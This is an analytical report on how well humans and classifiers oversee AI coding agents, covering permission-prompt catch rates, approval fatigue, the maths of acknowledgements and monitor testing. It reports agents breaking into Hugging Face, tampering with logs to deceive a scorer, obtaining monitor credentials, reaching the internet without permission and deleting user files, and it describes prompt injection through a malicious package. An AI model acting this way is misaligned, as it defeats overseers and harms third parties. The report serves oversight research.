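Car drivers are probably a closer comparison for the engineer than ships' officers in one respect. The officers in the MAIB cases were mostly asleep or drunk, whereas someone using a coding agent in the daytime is usually awake and sober but busy with other things. A check designed to detect sleep will seldom catch that kind of inattention. At night, when the engineer might fall asleep, the ship cases are more relevant and a presence check has a clearer purpose.

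Waking someone may help less when they are supervising an AI agent. If an alarm had woken Danio's chief officer an hour before the grounding, he would have seen a lighthouse that should not have been ahead of him. The engineer would wake to hundreds of new log lines, and the copied records might look normal in every line. She would have to work out what the agent had been doing before she could tell that anything was wrong, and it could keep deleting records while she read.

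Software can record whether an operator opened the log before pressing the button and how long she kept it open, which a pedal or a reset button on a ship's bridge cannot do. If she always presses within three seconds and never opens the log, the company can tell that she is responding without checking, without waiting for an accident to reveal it. If the log stays open for three minutes, the company cannot tell whether she read it or left her desk.

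## How often do people stop a dangerous action by an AI agent?

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Other researchers, using different tasks, have found that reviewers stop between about 28% and 60% of the dangerous actions or faults they are shown, a share called the catch rate. None of these tests put people in the overnight engineer's position, alone with a real database after hours of routine prompts.

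### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

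The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
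|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could have stopped a command, 110 would still have gone through, compared with 116 with the classifier alone. In other settings, a second reviewer adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. If the overnight agent proposed 20 such commands in a year, an engineer with the testers' average catch rate would stop about three of them, an engineer with the late-session rate would stop about one, and the classifier would stop about 18.

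### Weaknesses of the test

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between the two groups. Choosing at random when the command appeared would have made the comparison fair, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the study did this. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts. Suppose careful testers always refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always refuse 5%. If the early group was four-fifths careful and the late group entirely hasty, the rate would fall from 17% to 5% without anyone's attention changing.

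Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, but the overall rate sets a rough limit. If refusal rates stayed between 5% and 17% throughout, the late group's share *s* was largest when everyone else refused 17%:

17 × (1 − *s*) + 5 × *s* = 13.6

This gives an *s* of about 0.28, or some 300 people. The 5% figure therefore rests on about 15 refusals at most.

The testers were not working on their own code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. Someone who would have to restore the database herself might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

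A catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. The classifier's 0.4% rate of false blocks on real work suggests it did not reach 89% by blocking nearly everything.

Anthropic published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obvious the danger was. In an earlier test on real cases, which Anthropic reported in March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, compared with 11% of the commands in the tester study. With only 52 cases, the difference could be chance.

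The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he accepted the main finding, because people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep a system safe. He also stressed that the classifier had missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim in the announcement, about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

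Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual figure even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

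These weaknesses make the decline during a session more doubtful than the low average. With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% average has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the figure applies to people with something at stake.

### Experiments by other researchers

In the closest independent experiment, people supervised an AI personal assistant instead of a coding agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

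One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them concerned an overreaching action.

Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

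For a second group of 44 participants, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first. It allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven overreaching actions. The participants blocked 53.9% of those seven and let the rest through. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people noticeably stricter, although a modest effect could go undetected in groups this small.

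The remaining 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who were asked to approve each action individually. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

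Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review an agent's code rather than its commands. Thirty-six people who knew some Python used a coding agent for two rounds of three short tasks. In one task per round, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

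Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed it in 18 of 35 in the second. They usually did not realise when they had missed a defect, and rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one.

An obvious failure may have briefly made people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

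Participants who found the defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A presence check that used typing as a sign of attention would therefore have rated the people who missed the defect as more attentive.

People may do even worse when the agent misleads them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Are You Sure?* that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

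| Test | What people reviewed | How common the bad cases were | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands in a coding session | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, people approving every action | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 18 prompts | 59.6% |
| Yan, people reviewing what a model passed on | Everyday actions in plain language | 7 of 10 prompts | 53.9% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | Finished code | One hidden defect in 3 tasks | 27.8% |
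| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | Finished code | One hidden defect in 3 tasks | 51.4% |

Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command each, had the lowest catch rate. That fits the baggage-screening experiments, in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. But the tests differ in many other ways, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

### Do the same people become less careful?

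A study has to follow the same people over time to show that reviewers become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used seven months of data from 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared software project, which someone normally reviews before it is added.

These people approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

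Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than growing trust. They argue that someone who had learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. However, if the agents' code improved, a careful reviewer would also comment less and approve more. The agents received updates in 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

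Workload may have contributed too. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so reviewers may have had a growing backlog and less time for each change. The study therefore gives good evidence that the same people became more likely to approve changes, but not that they became careless.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users' 97% approval rate, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, reveals very little about how many dangerous commands they miss. Let *d* be the share of prompts that propose something dangerous, *c* the user's catch rate and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Then

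approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c* − (1 − *d*) × *f*

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of prompts, while a user who never reads them approves 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 prompts in 1,000, and at least 29 of those are harmless. That user may be refusing clumsy or unnecessary commands and could still miss the dangerous one.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may be paying less attention, the agent may be proposing better commands, or the users who refused most often may have switched to another mode. Users reject 39% of plans, so they are at least willing to say no.

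In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers how closely they look at an agent's actions before approving them. Of 203 who used coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can miss the harm from a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

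Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey relies on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't show how many dangerous actions they let through.

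### When nobody sees the prompt

Users turn the prompts off at the start of a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions, which lowers the catch rate further. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and people caught 13.6% of those they saw, they would catch about 10% overall.

Others write rules that approve some commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can run almost any program. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule can allow more than its author intended. Someone tired of approving small Python scripts might allow every command that starts Python, but a Python script can also delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic considers rules this broad practically equivalent to allowing everything, and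 auto mode does not apply them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when these safeguards fail. It covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

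The researchers identified a failure in user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both problems. Most of these failures therefore happened because nobody was reviewing the agent's actions, rather than because somebody approved an action despite a clear warning.

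People can't catch a dangerous action by reading a prompt carefully if the prompt doesn't show the danger. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever the script contains. Willison describes a similar attack, where a malicious software package includes instructions for the agent to download another program before running the project's tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and a person shown the same command would have little more information to judge it by.

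Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files it altered. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. The tests did not measure how often real users would have rejected them.

The 290 reports can't show how often agents damage files. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than an uneventful session, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were. For the same reason, the 80 reports of unreviewed actions don't prove that turning off prompts is riskier than clicking through them.

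### Does the design of agents weaken oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers give people a task they cannot do well and get worse at the more they do it. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's commands, following its plan and anticipating side effects. The interface presents all this to suit the agent's workflow. People respond by taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says.

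Mitchell and colleagues also argue that users gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake, an effect they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who no longer writes code, for example, gets less practice at recognising bad code. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the operator has to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong.

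The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop. Developers can use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour agents that write reassuring summaries and simplified plans, which would make careless approval even more likely. This is a hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure whether it happens.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because tired people seldom read explanations closely and an explanation can be wrong. They reject the idea that well-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that would require advances nobody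 has yet demonstrated.

Their account of overload has better support than their account of lost skill. Wu and colleagues found that 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, even though most said that agents reduced their workload. But Dissanayake and colleagues found in their experiment that people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a real effect, and a single comparison between people can't show whether anyone's skill has declined.

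Mitchell and colleagues still support human review of agents, but they want developers to ask reviewers for fewer and more important decisions, and employers to give them breaks, training and time for scrutiny.

### The case for keeping human review

The main reason to keep a person involved is that only the user knows what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its March report, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. One user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history, though the user could have said at once whether they wanted that.

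In AmPermBench, a benchmark Yan cites, automated permission systems also missed some cases where an agent went too far after receiving deliberately ambiguous instructions.

Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it said that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that people who already checked every action carefully might be worse off with it. This is consistent with the tester study, which measured how people handle a long run of mostly routine prompts.

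For the overnight migration, the company could leave thousands of copying commands to the classifier and ask the engineer only before the agent deletes the old database. She would then read one prompt instead of hundreds, about the step that is hardest to undo. But she might still make the wrong decision. The model in Yan's study referred all seven overreaching actions to a person, and people still approved 46% of them. They were supervising a simulated assistant, whereas the engineer would be responsible for her employer's records. None of these experiments measured how well people review a rare, serious decision about their own work.

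## What does an acknowledgement prove about the system?

An acknowledgement alone proves very little about the system. Suppose the overnight agent finishes copying and asks to delete the old database, and the engineer clicks "approve". The company now knows that somebody clicked, but it needs to know whether the new database holds every record, because the deletion will destroy any that weren't copied. The click is evidence that the copy is complete only if several other things are true, and the engineer can confirm few of them from her screen.

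### From a button press to a safe system

An acknowledgement shows that supervision is working only if a person, rather than a script, pressed the button, and she is the person whose judgement the company relies on. She must have been alert, looked at the agent's work and seen accurate information. She must also have understood that information and judged correctly whether the agent should go on. Her decision then has to take effect, since ordering a stop does no good if the agent keeps running.

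The table shows how far each kind of response tests these conditions.

| Condition | Presence check | Alert acknowledgement | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody pressed | Yes, unless a script did | Yes, unless a script did | Yes, unless a script did |
| The right person pressed | Only with a login or similar check | Only with a login or similar check | Only with a login or similar check |
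| That person was alert | Awake enough to press | Awake enough to press | Awake enough to press |
| They looked at the system | No | No, perhaps only at the alert | No, perhaps only at the button |
| The information was accurate | No | No | No |
| They understood it | No | No | No |
| They judged it correctly | Asks for no judgement | Records no judgement | Records a judgement, which may be wrong |
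| Their decision took effect | No | No | Yes, if the software enforces a refusal |

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticise systems that include people only "to check a box" without making real use of their judgement. They argue that a supervisor has to understand what goes into a system, what comes out and how its parts interact. This may be impossible for some work. When an AI model changes the code of a complex program, even the program's developers often don't know what the change will affect, so merely watching the changes achieves little.

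The conditions also explain why catch rates are hard to interpret. If the right person is at the screen and the software enforces refusals, the catch rate is a product of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

catch rate = P(looks) × P(information is accurate) × P(understands) × P(judges correctly)

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, about one in seven. That rate alone doesn't show why they missed the rest. They might have read only one prompt in seven and refused every dangerous command they read, or they might have read every prompt but recognised the danger only one time in seven. Fewer prompts could help with the first problem, while the second calls for clearer prompts or more training.

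Even a chain of fairly reliable steps can fail often. If each of the eight conditions in the table holds 95% of the time when the earlier ones do, all eight hold only 66% of the time.

### How a press changes the probability of a fault

A press is evidence about a fault only if it is more likely, or less likely, when there is a fault. Let *p* be the probability of a fault before the press, *a* the probability of a press if there is a fault, and *b* the probability of a press if there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

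probability of a fault after a press = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

When the overnight agent copies records into the wrong table, the engineer's half-hourly chime still sounds and she presses as usual. She is as likely to press when there is a fault as when there isn't, so *a* equals *b*, the two cancel out, and the probability of a fault stays at *p*, where it was before she pressed. Sixteen presses in a night don't change it either. If the agent's own clicks can reset the timer, a press could even be a sign of a fault, because an agent that has strayed from its task might click more than one that hasn't.

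An approval can carry some information, because people refuse dangerous actions more often than sound ones. Suppose that 1% of the actions an agent proposes are dangerous, and that the engineer approves 97% of the sound actions and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. After an approval, the probability that the action is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) ÷ (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089

or about 0.89%, compared with 1% before she looked. Out of 10,000 proposed actions, 100 would be dangerous. She would approve about 86 of those, along with 9,603 of the 9,900 sound ones.

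A refusal is stronger evidence than an acknowledgement. It raises the probability that the action is dangerous from 1% to about 4.4%, so most of the actions she refuses are still harmless.

The example combines figures from different groups. The 86.4% comes from the testers in Anthropic's study, and the 97% is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users approve. Using the 97% as the approval rate for sound actions makes almost no difference if dangerous ones are rare. The 1% is invented. The calculation also assumes that dangerous commands are as easy to recognise in real work as they were in the study. If the prompt doesn't show the danger, as with a script whose contents she can't see, her approval leaves the probability at 1%.

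Other reviewers' approvals are stronger or weaker evidence that an action is sound, depending on how well each reviewer tells dangerous actions from sound ones. The next table starts from the same 1%.

| Who approves | Sound actions approved | Dangerous actions approved | Probability of danger after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more other prompts | 97% (assumed) | 95% | 0.98% |
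| Anthropic's testers, on average | 97% (assumed) | 86.4% | 0.89% |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 94% | 40.4% | 0.43% |
| The auto mode classifier | 99.6% | 11% | 0.11% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Yan's participants judged everyday actions that went beyond the user's request, and the classifier's two rates come from separate tests. Even so, the late-session approvals provide almost no evidence, since they lower the probability by only two hundredths of a percentage point.

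An alert raises the probability of a fault, and acknowledging the alert doesn't lower it. Suppose a monitor flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of sound ones, as the classifier did in those tests. If 1% of actions are dangerous, about 69% of the alerts are real. The engineer would press "acknowledge" whether the alert was real or false, so the probability is still 69% after she presses it. If her panel then turned the alert from red to green, it would mislead anyone who glanced at it.

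The probability of a real fault should fall after she investigates and finds nothing wrong, but perhaps by less than people expect. Suppose she clears 90% of false alarms and mistakenly clears 30% of real faults. After she clears an alert, there is still a 43% chance that the fault is real, because the alert was strong evidence and her verdict is not reliable enough to outweigh it.

Presence checks can still reduce harm, even though they give no information about faults. Let *p* be the probability of a fault and *s* the chance that somebody stops it in time. The probability of a fault that nobody stops in time is then *p* × (1 − *s*). If having an engineer awake raises *s* from 20% to 70%, that probability falls from 0.8% to 0.3%, while *p* stays at 1%. This works only if she learns of the fault from something other than the presence check and recognises it as a fault.

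### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble several times and investigated some of them. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on a shared server, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept their access to the server |
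| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, an alert led responders to evidence of an administrator-level compromise | Staff took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Staff had brought a rebuilt server online and blocked the weaknesses they knew of | Evaluations of the models' hacking skills resumed |
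| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not recognise the breach while it was happening | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI recognised its agents' role and told Hugging Face |

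Responders investigated the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, rather than sleeping through it or dismissing it by reflex. They correctly traced the activity to an evaluation and found that the agents were using the message board. They understood much of what they found, but the on-call staff misjudged what it meant for the test. A presence check would have shown that these people were awake and responsive, and a louder alarm would have given them no new information.

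On 5 July the staff reacted more firmly. They recognised the compromise, took the server offline the same day and removed the shared credential from new research jobs. But they then repaired the route the agents had used and restarted the same kind of evaluation, and the agents were back on the internet within a day.

OpenAI reports that in July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Yet one team had seen agents using it in May, and responders had come across it again in June. An acknowledgement from the right person can't reveal this kind of gap between what a company knows and what its leaders know, because it doesn't record what that person has been told. OpenAI has since said it will specify which teams must take part in such a response and who may approve restarting the work.

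It is unclear why the staff misjudged the June alert. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises OpenAI for leaving its employees' reasoning out of its report. The evaluation asked models to hack, so it should have produced suspicious activity. Once staff traced the alert to the test, they may have thought it needed no further explanation.

Pressure to finish the tests may also have mattered. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on its security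 practices. Neither account shows that this pressure affected the people on call on 27 June.

Habituation is a poor explanation for what OpenAI describes, because the people involved looked each time an alert came. The cry-wolf effect is possible, but we can't tell without knowing their reasoning. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Checking the agent directly

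For the overnight migration, state verification means finding out what the agent did, whether it had permission to do it, and what has happened to the records. The company also has to test the equipment it uses to find this out.

#### Logs that the agent cannot change

The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. An agent that copies the wrong column without noticing will report success, just as it would if it had copied the right one, so *a* is close to *b* in the formula. The company should therefore take its record from the database server, which can log every command it receives regardless of what the agent reports.

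The log also has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they told Fortune that the agents had undertaken "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". The agents were trying to convince an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately.

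OpenAI also found attempts to erase or alter records, but says that none it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. If so, the monitors had a sound record of events even though the agents were trying to falsify it. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They may not have switched it off, but a company can't assume that agents will be unable to reach its monitor just because it is a separate program.

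An agent's written reasoning can reveal a purpose that a list of commands would hide. OpenAI found its models "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer. But unlike a command log, this record depends on what the agent writes about its own actions, and a future model might write less.

#### Comparing actions with permitted limits

A log is more useful when software compares it with a list of what the agent may do. The overnight agent might be allowed to read the old database and write to the new one, but not to delete anything until the engineer approves. A program can check each command against these limits in a fraction of a second, and it applies the same check to the five-thousandth command as to the first.

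The company has to write the limits down beforehand. Manheim and Homewood argue that control requires either clearly defined limits or a person who can judge at once what is acceptable. Limits work well for a narrow task such as copying records. They are harder to write for an agent told to find out why a program is slow, because nobody knows in advance which files the agent will need.

A limit also applies only to what is written in it. If the agent may change records in the new database, it can give every customer the wrong address without breaking a rule.

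#### Checking real effects

The company can find such errors by examining the results. It could count the records in both databases, compare total account balances, and have a program pick 500 customers at random and compare every field. It could also test the backup by restoring it on a spare machine, since a deletion matters much less if the backup works.

Each check detects some faults and misses others. A count would reveal missing customers but not swapped addresses. Comparing fields for a random sample of 500 customers would probably reveal swapped addresses if many customers had them. But if only ten customers in 100,000 had the wrong address, the sample would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time.

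By the same formula, a good set of checks can lower the probability of a fault much more than an approval does. Suppose the checks detect 90% of faults and raise a false alarm for 1% of sound migrations. If the probability of a fault was 1% beforehand, a clean result lowers it to about 0.1%, while an approval at the testers' average rate lowered it only to 0.89%. The figures for the checks are invented, but a company could measure the real ones by running the checks on deliberately damaged copies of the database.

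Manheim and Homewood give the speedometer as a simple example of an instrument that makes oversight possible, because it measures speed more accurately than the driver's senses can. The migration checks could do the same for the engineer. Her approval would mean more if the prompt showed their results next to the command, because she could then judge whether 2,000 missing records matter.

#### Testing the monitor

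A monitor that reports no problems may have stopped working. To check, the company can plant a harmless violation, such as a command that reads a forbidden but empty file, and see whether the alarm sounds. American train crews test their alerters in a similar way before departure.

OpenAI plans to do this for its own research systems. It is adding tripwires and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. It also wants to use its own models to attack those controls, because a secure system can become insecure after an unrelated change. The company argues that it needs several independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them.

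A few successful tests are not enough to show that a monitor is reliable. If it catches all of *n* planted violations, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 successes in a row, the monitor could still be missing up to 14% of such violations. The company would need about 300 successes to bring the figure down to 1%. Even then, the result applies only to violations like the ones the company planted.

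The test also has to check that the stop works, because a quick acknowledgement doesn't show that it does. When a model at OpenAI reached the live internet during training on 20 September 2026, a person acknowledged the monitor's alert within minutes. But according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the automatic stop then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

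OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the system was safe enough to run, relied on two assumptions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet* quotes the company as saying it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second held, at least this time, but detection prevents further harm only if something then stops the agent. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts of its own to break the system. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient.

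### What state verification can miss

Logs can be incomplete. A server may record that the agent started a script without recording what the script did, or a monitor may lose its connection and receive nothing. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems* carries a Reuters report in which an unnamed source says earlier tests of OpenAI's models had produced cases of disconnected monitoring systems. Reuters could not establish whether these cases were linked to the breach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say which. A missing log should count as a warning, because an empty screen looks the same whether the agent is idle or the monitor is disconnected.

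Some effects also occur outside the company's own systems. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, but they needed information from Hugging Face to establish what the credentials meant. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of one of OpenAI's servers. The engineer would be in a similar position if the agent had emailed customer records to a stranger, because every count in both databases would still match.

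People can also misjudge a correct reading, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who slip from reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a particular kind of failure. Further review can correct a slip, but they argue it can't make up for missing understanding. The June case looks closer to a lack of understanding, since the responders had found the message board and the on-call staff still did not treat it as a reason to stop. A company can rely less on such judgements by deciding in advance which readings require a pause, as OpenAI did with its later paging rules.

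The agents' speed limits what a human check can achieve. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours. A careful check every morning could have come too late, even if it was accurate and the reader drew the right conclusion.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made this estimate after studying the incident in detail, and a monitor will usually do better on a known case than on a new one. The estimate also doesn't include how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised in those weeks. The September incident is a fairer test, and the monitor raised the alert quickly then.

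The estimate also leaves out what people do after they are paged. The 27 June alert reached OpenAI's staff fourteen days before the breach, and they let the evaluation continue.

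## What does a second person add, and what if nobody answers?

A second person can be a backup, whom the system calls only when the first person doesn't respond, or a reviewer, who checks the same decisions as the first. The overnight engineer's colleague is a backup, which protects the company if the engineer falls asleep, but not if she is awake and approves the wrong command. If the colleague doesn't answer either, the system takes its default action. Stopping the agent can do more damage than letting it run.

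### Backups and reviewers

Escalating an alarm only when nobody answers leaves a gap, because any answer stops the alarm from reaching a second person. OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the alert of 27 June, so this rule would not have called anyone else. Anthropic's testers also answered their dangerous prompts, so a backup would not have been told about the 910 commands they approved.

Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts about real faults in a year. The engineer sleeps through five and wrongly dismisses 30 of the other 95. A backup who correctly handled every unanswered alert would catch the five she slept through, but none of the 30 she dismissed. A reviewer who checked every alert she dismissed and caught half her mistakes would catch 15.

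The reviewer has far more work than the backup, because they also have to look at all the false alarms that she dismissed correctly. The telephone wakes the backup only when she doesn't answer. A company could therefore keep a backup on call all night and bring in a reviewer only for decisions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the old database.

### How many mistakes would a second reviewer catch?

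If two reviewers miss dangerous actions with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both miss is *p* × *q*. Anthropic's figures allow a test of this. The testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0%, so both should have missed

0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%, and together they should have stopped about 90.5%. In fact they stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about 0.6 percentage points instead of the expected 1.5.

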